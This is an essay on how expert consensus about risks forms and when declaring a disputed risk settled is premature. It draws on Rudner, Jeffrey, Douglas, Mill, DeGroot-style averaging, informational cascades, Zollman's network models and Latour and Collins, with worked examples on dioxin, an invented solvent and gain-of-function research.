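# How Expert Consensus Forms, and When Declaring a Disputed Risk Settled Is Premature

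## What a consensus is, and what it means to call a risk settled

Expert consensus is agreement on a stated claim among nearly all the experts competent to judge it. Most people cannot check for themselves whether a pesticide causes cancer or a vaccine is safe, so governments, courts and the public rely on that agreement. Bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summarize it for governments, and judges defer to it when expert witnesses contradict each other. Philosophers study when this reliance is reasonable as part of social epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how groups come to know things.

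A declared settlement is a public statement by someone with authority that a claim about a risk is no longer open to reasonable dispute. These statements cause trouble when experts still disagree. For example, a minister may tell the public that a chemical is harmless, or a prominent scientist may say that disaster is certain, while specialists are still arguing over the data. Judging a declared settlement fairly requires knowing what the experts agreed on, which experts they were, and how much evidence the claim required.

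### Scope and depth of agreement

Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reviews two views on the scope of a consensus, meaning which experts have to agree. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker ignores people outside the field, such as those who still deny that the earth is round, but he counts an agreement within a community of experts as a consensus only if nobody dissents. Miller thinks this is too strict because any large field will contain a few holdouts. For example, a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but it would be odd to conclude that the field is divided. For Miller, a consensus exists once the view has a secure place in the field's institutions and dissenters are at the margins. The words "nearly all" in the definition above follow Miller. A weakness of his test is that dissenters can end up at the margins either because colleagues refuted them or because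 colleagues punished them, and it is hard to tell from outside which happened.

The scope of a consensus also depends on the claim. With a suspected carcinogen, pathologists examine the tissue samples, toxicologists work out how the effect varies with dose, and epidemiologists follow people who were exposed to the substance at work. Unanimous agreement among the pathologists is weak evidence of what the epidemiologists think.

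The depth of a consensus is how much the experts share besides the conclusion. They may agree on the claim and the reasons for it, on the claim alone, or only on the wording. Steve Fuller, a sociologist of science whom Miller discusses, accepts only agreement that rests on shared standards of evidence. When people reach the same belief separately, each for private reasons, he calls the result accidental and compares it to an opinion poll in which rewording the question changes the size of the majority. Miller sets a weaker condition, arguing that researchers need common concepts and standards of evidence but can still form a consensus when their deeper convictions differ.

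Full agreement on reasons is rare in large projects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes a puzzle the philosopher John Hardwig raised about particle physics experiments. Each specialist contributes expertise the others lack, so no one on the team fully understands the evidence for the final result. Each takes the others' work on trust, so a consensus in such a field is partly an agreement about whom to believe.

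Agreement on wording alone is the shallowest kind, and outsiders easily mistake it for genuine agreement. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives an example from research on dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats given dioxin, and regulators came to rely on it heavily. Pathologists have since re-examined the slides of female rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. For the 1990 reading, a contractor assembled seven pathologists at the paper industry's request. They could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted, and the published account described four votes out of seven as a consensus, which Douglas points out is a simple majority. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

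### The parts of a risk claim

A risk claim is about how likely a harm is, over what period, and how bad it would be. It depends on a claim about hazard, which is the kind of harm something can cause. Experts can agree on some of these parts while disagreeing widely on others.

In an invented example, a solvent called Q has leaked into the drinking water of a town of 100,000 people. In the laboratory, the rate of liver cancer was 10 percentage points higher in rats given a high daily dose than in rats given none. Every toxicologist accepts that Q can cause liver cancer, that the cancer is usually fatal, and that the relevant period is a lifetime of drinking the water. For simplicity, we also assume that people respond to Q as rats do. The townspeople take in one hundredth of the rats' dose, relative to body weight, and nobody has tested a dose that low.

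So the toxicologists have to extend the curve to lower doses. Some draw a straight line, on which a hundredth of the dose gives a hundredth of the effect, or 1 extra cancer per 1,000 people. Others have biological reasons to think that the effect falls with the square of the dose, which gives a ten-thousandth of the effect, or 1 extra cancer per 100,000 people. The town should expect 100 extra cancers on the first estimate and one on the second. A journalist could truthfully report that experts agree Q is a carcinogen, or that they differ a hundredfold about how many cancers it will cause in the town.

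Some toxicologists held that dioxin has a threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer. Others held that any dose carries some risk, which shrinks with the dose. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not. The 1978 rat study was too small to show which view was right. It used about 50 female rats at each dose, so if the lowest dose caused cancer in one rat in a hundred, the expected number of extra cases at that dose was 0.5.

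The example of Q also shows the difference between three claims that people often confuse: that experts agree, that what they agree on is true, and that officials may act on it. The toxicologists agree that Q causes cancer in humans, but they could all be wrong, for instance if rat livers process the solvent differently from human livers. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce tied truth to agreement, but he meant the opinion that all who investigate are fated to agree on in the end, which is a much stronger standard than a poll of specialists on a given date.

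Whether officials may act on a risk is also a separate question from whether experts agree about it. In 2000, when Douglas was writing, American regulators set the threshold for cancer-causing chemicals at a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000,000. Both estimates for Q are well above that, so officials could order a clean-up while the toxicologists' estimates still differed a hundredfold. If the threshold were 1 in 10,000, whether officials could act would depend on which estimate was right.

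### How much evidence is enough

Nobody can prove a scientific hypothesis with certainty, so anyone who accepts or rejects one may be making a mistake. The philosopher Carl Hempel called this chance of error inductive risk. In this report, the term also covers the harm the error causes, because that harm affects how much evidence people should require.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that accepting or rejecting hypotheses, which is part of a scientist's job, requires ethical judgment. The evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. For example, we would want far more confidence that the amount of poison in a drug is not lethal than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. Rudner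 also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Douglas shows the same choice in ordinary toxicology. A statistical test can indicate an effect that does not exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative), and in a given experiment, making one error rarer makes the other more common. In dioxin research, false positives lead to rules that are stricter than necessary and cost industry money, while false negatives lead to rules that are too lax to protect the public from illness. Using more animals would reduce both errors, but a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the 1990s. Someone therefore has to judge how much expense is justified to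 prevent a given amount of illness, which statistics cannot determine.

Douglas follows Hempel in holding that wanting a hypothesis to be true adds nothing to the evidence for it. Values bear on how much evidence to require, and they matter little where the chance of error is tiny or an error would have no effect outside the laboratory. Critics doubt that wanting a result can be separated so clearly from deciding how much evidence to require in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Daniel Steel and Kyle Whyte, who examined drug companies' testing guidelines and argued that the same decision could come from either a wish for a certain result or a judgement about the consequences of error.

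Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from Rudner's premises. Suppose tests on a sample of polio vaccine give a certain probability that the whole lot is free of live virus. A physician about to inoculate children needs a higher probability than a veterinarian about to inoculate monkeys. If the scientist simply accepts the lot as safe, or rejects it, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey argued that scientists should report the probability instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave each user to combine it with the good and bad consequences of the decision at hand.

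Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.9, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view. He also acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and that it does not resemble actual scientific practice, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to his position, but he did not think they made Rudner's tenable.

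Douglas's answer is more practical and seems stronger. Scientists speak with authority, so other people act on what they affirm, and she holds them responsible for the consequences they can foresee. Scientists also make many choices before they have a probability to report. By the time a toxicologist gives a figure for dioxin, pathologists have classified borderline slides as cancerous or harmless, and someone has chosen whether to assume a threshold dose or a risk that rises steadily with dose. Not telling the pathologists which dose each rat received would help, but only partly in this case, because the higher doses caused liver damage visible under the microscope. An official who receives only the final number cannot see or reverse those choices. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument but defends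 his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing in part that public decisions differ from private ones.

Jeffrey was still right about the last step. A probability serves people with different stakes better than a verdict does, provided the scientists explain how they reached it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a current version of this division of labour, in which assessors report the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate so that decision makers can judge whether to proceed or gather more data first. Even the choice of tests can involve values. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), when evidence about the usefulness of rival AI evaluations is incomplete, someone must make a normative judgement about whether the differences between them matter.

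### When a declaration is premature

Declaring a risk settled is premature if the evidence and the state of expert opinion do not support the declaration when the speaker makes it, even if it later proves true. Suppose a minister declares low doses of Q harmless after one study of 50 rats found no extra cancers, and thirty years of medical records later show that the minister was right. The declaration was still premature, because the rat study could not have revealed a risk of 1 in 1,000, so the minister was guessing. A town that learns to trust such guesses will sooner or later trust a wrong one. Miller has a related category for whole fields, a consensus that happens to be correct but could easily have been wrong.

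If a declaration that a risk was settled rested on strong and varied evidence and had the support of nearly all competent experts, a later discovery that overturns it shows that it was wrong, but not that it was premature. Sometimes nobody is at fault for such an error. For claims about probability, the outcome is also weak evidence of whether the estimate was sound. If an expert gives a disaster a 5 per cent chance, the estimate may have been sound whether or not the disaster happens.

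Calling a risk settled can mean either that the danger is negligible or that it is established. Claims that a danger is negligible often rest on tests that found nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which covers tests where evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI model, notes that early drug approvals treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and counts thalidomide among the failures that followed. The paper accepts clean results as evidence and examines which claims they establish. If a model gave a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, a run of 520 independent prompts would come back clean only about once in 200 tries, so a clean run is good evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, about 95 runs in 100 would come back clean, so a clean run would do almost nothing to rule out that rate.

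An agency head who announced that Q *will* give 100 townspeople cancer would be making the opposite mistake on the same evidence, because the rat data are equally consistent with a forecast of one case. The same standard applies to both speakers, though one error may be more harmful than the other. When missing a danger would be far worse than raising a false alarm, officials have good reason to act early, and the two kinds of claim may need different amounts of proof. A precautionary ban on Q does not declare the risk settled, because officials can impose it while saying that the science is still uncertain.

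### Mill on dissent

Dissent here means a competent expert's public disagreement with the majority or official view. It is obviously useful when the majority is wrong, but John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that it is also needed when the majority is right.

Mill gave four grounds for not silencing an opinion. First, the opinion may be true, and anyone who denies this assumes their own infallibility. Second, even if it is false as a whole, it may contain the part of the truth that the prevailing view leaves out. Third, even if the prevailing view is the whole truth, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Fourth, they may forget what it means and keep repeating the words with no effect on how they behave. Mill called an opinion in this state a "dead dogma". People who have never met an objection to their opinion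 also tend to give it up when they meet a weak one.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people need to hear objections from those who believe them and will argue them as well as they can be argued, not only from their own teachers. He made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. In natural science, he wrote, some other explanation of the same facts is always possible, and someone has to show why it fails. He added that people could not be as sure of Newton's physics as they were if nobody had been allowed to question it.

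Mill still expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as knowledge improved, which he thought healthy if the doctrines were true but dangerous if they were false. He also accepted acting on an opinion before it is certain, provided opponents stay free to attack it, because an opinion that has survived every attempt at refutation has earned a trust that one shielded from criticism has not. On these terms, a health minister may tell the public that a vaccine is safe and act on that judgment, but may not use it as a reason to silence a competent critic.

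Mill's evidence is mostly historical and much of it comes from religion, so his claim that unchallenged beliefs decay is a plausible generalisation, not a measured result. He admitted that free discussion often hardens the committed on each side, and that calmer bystanders are the ones who benefit from it. He also saw that a society can keep its prevailing opinions "outwardly undisturbed" without jailing anyone, because people who depend on others for their living learn to keep their doubts to themselves. Anyone who counts the experts on each side of a question will miss these silent doubters.

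## How individual experts come to agree

Experts may agree about a risk because each of them has examined strong evidence or because they listened to one another, and it is hard to tell which by counting their opinions afterwards. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have used simple mathematical models to study how experts influence one another. In these models, experts may average their colleagues' estimates, hear the verdicts of people who spoke before them, or pool the results of their experiments. Most of the models assume that everyone is honest, but the group can still settle on a false conclusion.

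### Averaging estimates

Suppose three engineers estimate the chance that an old dam will fail within fifty years. Ana says 1 per cent, Ben says 10 and Chloe says 40. They share their figures, and each replaces their own with a weighted average of all three. The weights reflect how much each engineer trusts each member of the group, including themselves. The engineers repeat this until the figures stop changing.

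Researchers have invented this model several times. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, names the psychologist John French, the statistician Morris DeGroot and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner among its inventors. In symbols, x(t+1) = W x(t), where x(t) is the list of estimates after t rounds and W is the table of trust weights. Each row of W adds up to 1. Suppose the engineers' weights are as follows:

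| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chloe | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Ana's first revision is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 40, or 5.8 per cent. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Round | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 9.4% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 9.2% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 9.1% | 11.0% |
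| 5 | 8.9% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

The figures are approaching 9 per cent. This limit depends on each engineer's share of influence, which is the weight their first estimate carries in the final figure. Ana keeps 0.8 of her own influence in each round and receives 0.4 of everyone else's, so her share a must satisfy a = 0.8a + 0.4(1 − a), which gives a = 2/3. Ben and Chloe are in identical positions, so they have 1/6 each. The final figure is therefore (2/3 × 1) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 40) = 9 per cent.

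Now suppose that the others trust Chloe most, and that she has the weights Ana had before. The final figure becomes two thirds of 40 plus a sixth of 1 plus a sixth of 10, or 28.5 per cent. The group's estimate has more than tripled because its members trust a different person most, although nobody has inspected the dam in either case.

Some of Ana's influence came from her own stubbornness. If she had given her own estimate a weight of 0.4 and each colleague's 0.3, while they trusted her as much as before, her share of the influence would have fallen from two thirds to 0.4 and the group would have settled on 15.4 per cent. An engineer can gain influence through stubbornness as well as through a good reputation, and nobody could tell which it was from the final figure.

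The engineers also count the same opinions repeatedly. When Ben revises his estimate for the second time, Ana's new figure of 5.8 contains a tenth of his own first estimate, but he treats the whole figure as new information. Zollman points out that this double counting favours the people with the most connections.

Unequal influence can improve a group's estimate. If Ana has surveyed the dam and the others have only seen photographs, 9 per cent may well be a better estimate than the plain average of 17. Zollman reports that groups do best in these models when the more reliable members have more connections, and that equal influence works best when everyone is equally reliable. But the engineers may be wrong about who is reliable, and averaging does not correct that mistake.

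Lehrer and Wagner took a more favourable view in 1981, treating the figure the group reaches as a rational consensus if members are fully informed and update both their opinions and the credibility they give each other. Miller and Tucker disagree about the scope of a consensus, but both think this model is too idealized to teach us anything about real agreements. Miller also reports a reply from the philosopher Luca Gasparri, who argues that Lehrer and Wagner describe how a community builds trust and combines its beliefs, which Miller and Tucker leave out. Gasparri's point about the process is reasonable, but the dam example shows that the result needs separate support, because it depends on the weights and there must be good reasons for those.

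The three engineers' first estimates differed by a factor of 40, but after five rounds they were 8.9, 9.0 and 9.3 per cent. An official who heard only the final estimates might conclude that the three had separately arrived at almost the same number. Agreement reached this way doesn't show how uncertain the group was at the start, so anyone who wants to know that has to record the estimates before the discussion.

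Averaging does not always end in agreement. As *On Reaching a Consensus Using Degroot's Iterative Pooling* explains, the main question about the process is whether the experts' opinions converge. They do under weak assumptions, according to Zollman, but one small change can prevent it. In the bounded confidence model, people ignore any opinion too far from their own. If our engineers disregarded anyone more than 15 percentage points away and gave equal weight to the rest, Ana and Ben would meet at 5.5 per cent while Chloe stayed at 40. Models in which people learn whom to trust can also produce camps that trust their own members and discount everyone else.

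Experiments partly support the averaging model. Zollman describes two in which groups' estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the best-connected people, as the model predicts. In a third, people failed to discount information they had already heard, although the overall results did not fit the model. In a fourth, a group with fewer connections made smaller errors than one in which everyone heard everyone, contradicting the model's prediction that the fully connected group would be among the most accurate. People therefore appear to double count information, but the model's exact formula describes them only roughly.

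### Following earlier verdicts

Experts often learn only what their colleagues decided. This can lead to an informational cascade, in which people copy earlier verdicts whatever their own evidence indicates. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that copying can be rational for each person. One of its examples is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper under review. Since referees make mistakes, the earlier rejection is a reason to lean towards rejecting the paper too, and a third referee who hears of two rejections has a stronger reason.

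To illustrate their main model, suppose a food additive is harmful, but at the start harmful and harmless seem equally likely. Toxicologists give their verdicts one at a time. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and hears all the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them. Each then announces whichever answer seems more likely, or tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

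The first toxicologist follows her test, so she is right with probability 0.7. The second repeats the first verdict if his test agrees with it. If his test disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. After a correct first verdict, he is therefore also correct with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. After a wrong one, he is also wrong with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. This gives three possible outcomes for the first pair:

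- Both are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595.
- Both are wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195.
- They disagree, with probability 0.21.

Now suppose that both said "harmless" and the third toxicologist's test comes out "harmful". Her test cancels the first verdict, which leaves the second. That verdict is weaker evidence than a test because it may have come from a coin toss, but she should still put the probability of "harmless" at about 57 per cent. She therefore announces "harmless" against her own result. Everyone after her knows that she would have said so whatever her test showed, so they learn nothing from her verdict, and each of them faces the same choice she did.

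If the first two disagree, their tests must have pointed in opposite directions, so the third toxicologist decides as if she were the first. Eventually a pair agrees, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong answer is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7 per cent. After ten toxicologists, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 4 in 10,000.

A single toxicologist would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a cascade of a thousand is hardly more reliable. If the toxicologists instead wrote down their own test results and took a majority vote, the majority would be wrong 21.6 per cent of the time with three voters, 7.8 per cent with 11, and 2.6 per cent with 21. With 101 voters, it would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. The toxicologists have the same evidence in both cases, but in the cascade nearly all of it stays private.

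The figures for the vote illustrate Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that a large majority is very likely to be right if its members judge independently and each is right more often than not. Miller notes that it is unclear which real cases meet these conditions. Experts who share data, methods or training make correlated errors, and the stronger the correlation, the less a larger vote helps.

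A consensus produced by a cascade is also fragile, because it rests on the evidence of one or two people, however many have joined it, and later members know this. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that one public test result, even one slightly less reliable than a private test, can be enough to make the next person rely on her own evidence again. For a line of 1,000 people whose private tests are 75 per cent accurate, they calculated that the chance of ending in the right cascade is 81 per cent with no public results, 86 per cent with an average of one, and 98 per cent with an average of ten.

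The order of speakers matters too. If the best-informed person speaks first, the second person has reason to defer to her, and everyone else then follows. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a group may do better if its least informed members go first, since the best-informed are the most likely to trust their own evidence and break a mistaken cascade. The group can also have its first members decide before anyone's verdict becomes public.

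Laboratory experiments have largely confirmed the prediction for groups. Participants draw coloured marbles from a hidden bag, hear earlier guesses about its contents, and are paid for a correct answer. Zollman reports that the groups fail to use all the information their members hold. Individuals depart from the theory in both directions. Some follow their own draw when they should copy according to the model, which helps the people after them. Others keep treating late guesses as new evidence when those guesses are only copies. In one experiment, a participant who received evidence strong enough to overturn a cascade did not always act on it, so real cascades may be harder to break than the proofs suggest.

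The theory also assumes a limit to how strong one person's private evidence can be. If a person has some chance of receiving evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier verdicts, the group eventually reaches the right answer. Scientists also publish their data and arguments, and readers who can check these have less need to copy others' conclusions. The theory fits best where people see only the conclusions, as when specialists decide whether to sign a statement that colleagues have already signed, or when a small country's regulator approves a product because several larger countries have done so.

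### Sharing experimental results

Publishing all the data can create another problem, because scientists choose what to study next based on what they already believe. Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. The established treatment is well understood, and a new one may be better or worse. The researchers put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

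Even if the new treatment is better, both tests may come out slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so a better treatment has a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) of two unlucky results. When the four share these results and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below one half, so the four go back to the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from further work on the old one, so they never discover their mistake.

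If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have dropped to about 0.56. She would have run another test, and the group would have had another chance to find the better treatment.

Zollman took the general version of this model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. They imagined an endless line of people, each seeing only their two neighbours' results, and proved that under mild assumptions everyone ends up choosing the better option. The guarantee disappeared when they added a "royal family", a few people whose results everyone can see, because an unlucky run of results in the royal family could mislead the whole line at once.

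Zollman simulated researchers in three arrangements to find out whether this happens in small groups. In the ring, each person sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel is a ring with one member who shares results with everybody, and in the complete network everyone sees everyone's results. In 10,000 runs for each group size, researchers in the ring found the better treatment most often. Those in the complete network found it least often but were much faster. Zollman then tried every possible arrangement of up to six people and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability.

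Sparse communication helps because results that mislead by chance reach only some researchers, so a few keep testing a hypothesis that the others have dropped. If the hypothesis is right, their results gradually persuade the others to return to it. In Zollman's simulations, when only one of six researchers was still testing the new treatment, testing was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round in the complete network, where everyone sees everyone's results, as in the most reliable sparse one.

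The group can also err in the other direction, by favouring a new treatment that is worse, but that mistake corrects itself because people who use the treatment keep producing evidence about it. So the lasting errors are the ones that stop people from collecting data. Such errors could either understate or overstate a risk. A field that decides a chemical is harmless may stop funding studies of it. If a government bans a technology because everyone is certain it is dangerous, nobody will gain the experience that might show otherwise.

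### How far the network result extends

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the benefit of sparse communication mostly vanished (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501, which makes them very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525 and above.

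Larger groups also gained less from the ring network. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the truth in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in 100 per cent. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more reliable than the ring in this model, so Zollman was right about which network was more reliable. But the ring's advantage was noticeable only when the group was small, each batch of data was small and the two options were nearly equal.

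How much this objection matters depends on which of these conditions real disputes resemble. Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody knows, because the models leave out so much, and conclude that we should be less confident that the effect is common. Disputes about rare harms could plausibly fall in the difficult range, though, because small studies, like the rat study in the solvent Q example, can easily miss such harms. Zollman accepts in his recent review that diversity of opinion matters only for hard problems. He cites several experiments in which groups searching for good solutions did better when their members had limited information about each other.

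Even for hard problems, Rosenstock and colleagues see no need for scientists to ignore good data. A field can keep an unpopular hypothesis under consideration if some researchers are stubborn or curious enough to go on testing it, or if the field requires a minimum amount of data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. These remedies seem better than secrecy, and they suggest that dissenters who are slow to give in can be useful. But the online reference entry *transient diversity* quotes Zollman's warning that combining isolated researchers with extreme starting opinions makes disagreement last too long and leaves the group worse off than either condition alone would.

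The outcome changes again when someone wants the group to get the wrong answer. With the tobacco industry in mind, the philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner extended the model by adding policymakers who run no experiments and a propagandist who passes on only the results that suit an employer. The propagandist doesn't need to fake anything, because some honest studies will point the wrong way by chance, and it is enough to collect and publicize those.

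A hypothetical example shows how effective this can be. Suppose ten laboratories each run a test that is right 70 per cent of the time, and seven correctly find that a product is harmful. Two officials initially think the product is as likely to be harmful as not. One sees all ten results and should become about 97 per cent confident that it is harmful. A lobbyist sends the other only the three results that found no harm. Taking these at face value would lead the second official to put the probability of harm at about 7 per cent. The results are genuine and the calculation is correct, but the official has wrongly treated the selected results as a fair sample.

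In such cases more communication helps, because an official in direct contact with more laboratories sees more of the results that the lobbyist left out. Rosenstock and colleagues report that when Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added biased agents to the network, well-connected groups likewise did better than sparse ones. How much scientists should share therefore depends on whether the main danger is bad luck or manipulation.

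When scientists disagree, they mostly give reasons, and all these models leave that out too. An engineer can tell Chloe that she has misread the drainage plans, and a toxicologist can point out a contaminated sample. Zollman describes a few other models that include arguments. In one group of them, whether communication helps depends on how people share information and whether they will pass on criticisms of their own position. An averaged opinion or a copied verdict contains no reasoning for the next person to criticize, so a consensus with published reasons is easier to correct.

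### Scientists' positions on engineered pathogens

The dispute over gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new properties, offers some evidence about how experts take sides. In 2011, scientists reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread among mammals. Supporters said such work helps the world prepare for the next pandemic, while critics feared that an accident or a terrorist might cause one. Researchers voluntarily paused the experiments in January 2012 and resumed them in 2013.

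The dispute intensified again in 2014 after accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In July, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group circulated a petition for a longer moratorium and further discussion. A few weeks later, opponents formed Scientists for Science and defended the research and the existing safety rules in their own petition. Hundreds of scientists signed one or the other, including several Nobel laureates. In October, the Obama administration announced a moratorium.

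In *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017) asked what predicted which petition a scientist signed. They matched 378 signatories to 19,257 of their publications and used the author lists to work out who had collaborated with whom before the debate. They sorted the publications into eight specialties, such as virology, immunology and public health, using a statistical method that groups papers by vocabulary. They then estimated how the probability of signing each petition varied with a scientist's specialties and with the positions of past collaborators. The main analysis allowed for gender, country, qualifications, career length and the number of papers and collaborators.

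Scientists tended to sign the same petition as their collaborators, but the pattern differed between the two sides. Those who worked mainly on virology, immunology and, to a lesser degree, cellular biochemistry were more likely to defend the research. Once Edelmann and colleagues accounted for specialty, having collaborators on that side added much less to the prediction. On the other side, collaborators remained a strong predictor after the same adjustment, and specialties such as public health and evolutionary genetics predicted little once collaborators were included.

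Edelmann and colleagues suggest that the supporters drew on knowledge of their own field, including its safety procedures, while the critics came from many fields and joined largely through colleagues. This fits the general finding that people rely more on others' advice when they have less expertise. But the supporters were not necessarily better judges of the risk. Familiarity with a laboratory may give someone an accurate sense of its safety or make them complacent. Virologists know how containment works, but estimating what would follow an escape also takes knowledge of how epidemics spread.

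The study also cannot show that collaborators changed anyone's mind. It compares scientists at a single point in the dispute, and Edelmann and colleagues acknowledge that such data cannot fully identify a causal effect. Co-authors may have chosen each other because they already thought alike, or may have read the same evidence and reached the same view. A colleague's request may also have led someone to sign a petition they already agreed with. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what each scientist believed before and after hearing from the others.

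For the same reason, we cannot tell from the data which of the models fits. People who average opinions, people who copy earlier signatures and people who share results would all tend to end up on the same side as their collaborators. The data also do not show how opinion was divided in the field, because Edelmann and colleagues studied only people who had signed one of the petitions. This left out scientists who were undecided, uninterested or unwilling to take a public position. A reporter who counted the names on each petition would have learned how many supporters each side had recruited, but not how many scientists had weighed the risk for themselves.

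## How a contested claim becomes accepted fact in a research field

A dispute over a claim usually ends without a vote, as researchers stop arguing about the claim in print and start building on it. No one can say exactly when this happens. From the 1970s, sociologists studied the change by interviewing scientists and watching them work. Later researchers tried to detect it by using computers to analyze how papers cite one another.

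### How a claim loses its qualifications

The French sociologist Bruno Latour studied a hormone laboratory in California in the 1970s and set out his account of how facts are made in *Science in Action* (1987). He paid attention to the words that surround a claim each time another author repeats it. Suppose that two researchers, Smith and Lee, find extra liver cancers among workers who handled the solvent Q. Over the years, other papers might refer to their result in these ways:

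- "Smith and Lee, who studied only 200 workers, believe that Q may cause liver cancer."
- "Smith and Lee found that Q causes liver cancer."
- "Q causes liver cancer."
- "We gave the mice Q to induce tumours."

Successive versions drop first the small sample, then the names, and in the last sentence the claim has become part of a laboratory method that nobody thinks to defend. Latour called a claim in this state a black box, an engineering term for a device that people use without knowing what is inside.

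In Latour's account, Smith and Lee can't make their claim an accepted fact by themselves, because that depends on the people who use it afterwards. A rival could cast doubt on the claim again by writing that the workers also drank heavily. But the longer other researchers build on the claim, the harder it is to challenge, because a critic would have to reject their results too.

Citation can also turn a contested claim into accepted fact without new evidence. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that beta amyloid, a protein found in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, also damages muscle in the disease inclusion body myositis. He mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations between them that concerned the belief. Authors tended not to cite papers that weakened the belief, papers with no data of their own repeated it, and some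 authors cited a hypothesis as if it were fact.

Review articles can speed up a claim's acceptance. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) examined millions of journal articles and found that reviews substantially change the research communities they summarize. Researchers often then cite the review instead of the original studies, so a reader who follows the reference finds a summary rather than the data.

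### The core set

Only a few researchers have the skill and equipment to test a disputed claim, and everyone else in the field relies on them. The British sociologist Harry Collins called this group the core set. It includes the claim's supporters and opponents, who may have little in common beyond their ability to test it.

Collins's best-known case is the early search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, and by the late 1970s nearly all physicists had rejected his result. Collins interviewed the people involved during the dispute and found that they disagreed about which detectors were good. To judge whether Weber's detector was better than his critics', they needed to know whether detectable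 waves were reaching the earth, but finding that out required a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He argued that the core set escaped it partly through negotiation, in which reputations and one critic's forceful campaign counted alongside the data.

Collins held that people tend to be more certain of a finding the further they are from the core set that produced it. Members of the core set know how much judgement went into the result, while outsiders mostly see the conclusion. A minister who has read a two-page summary on Q may be surer of the result than the pathologist who had to decide which cells were cancerous.

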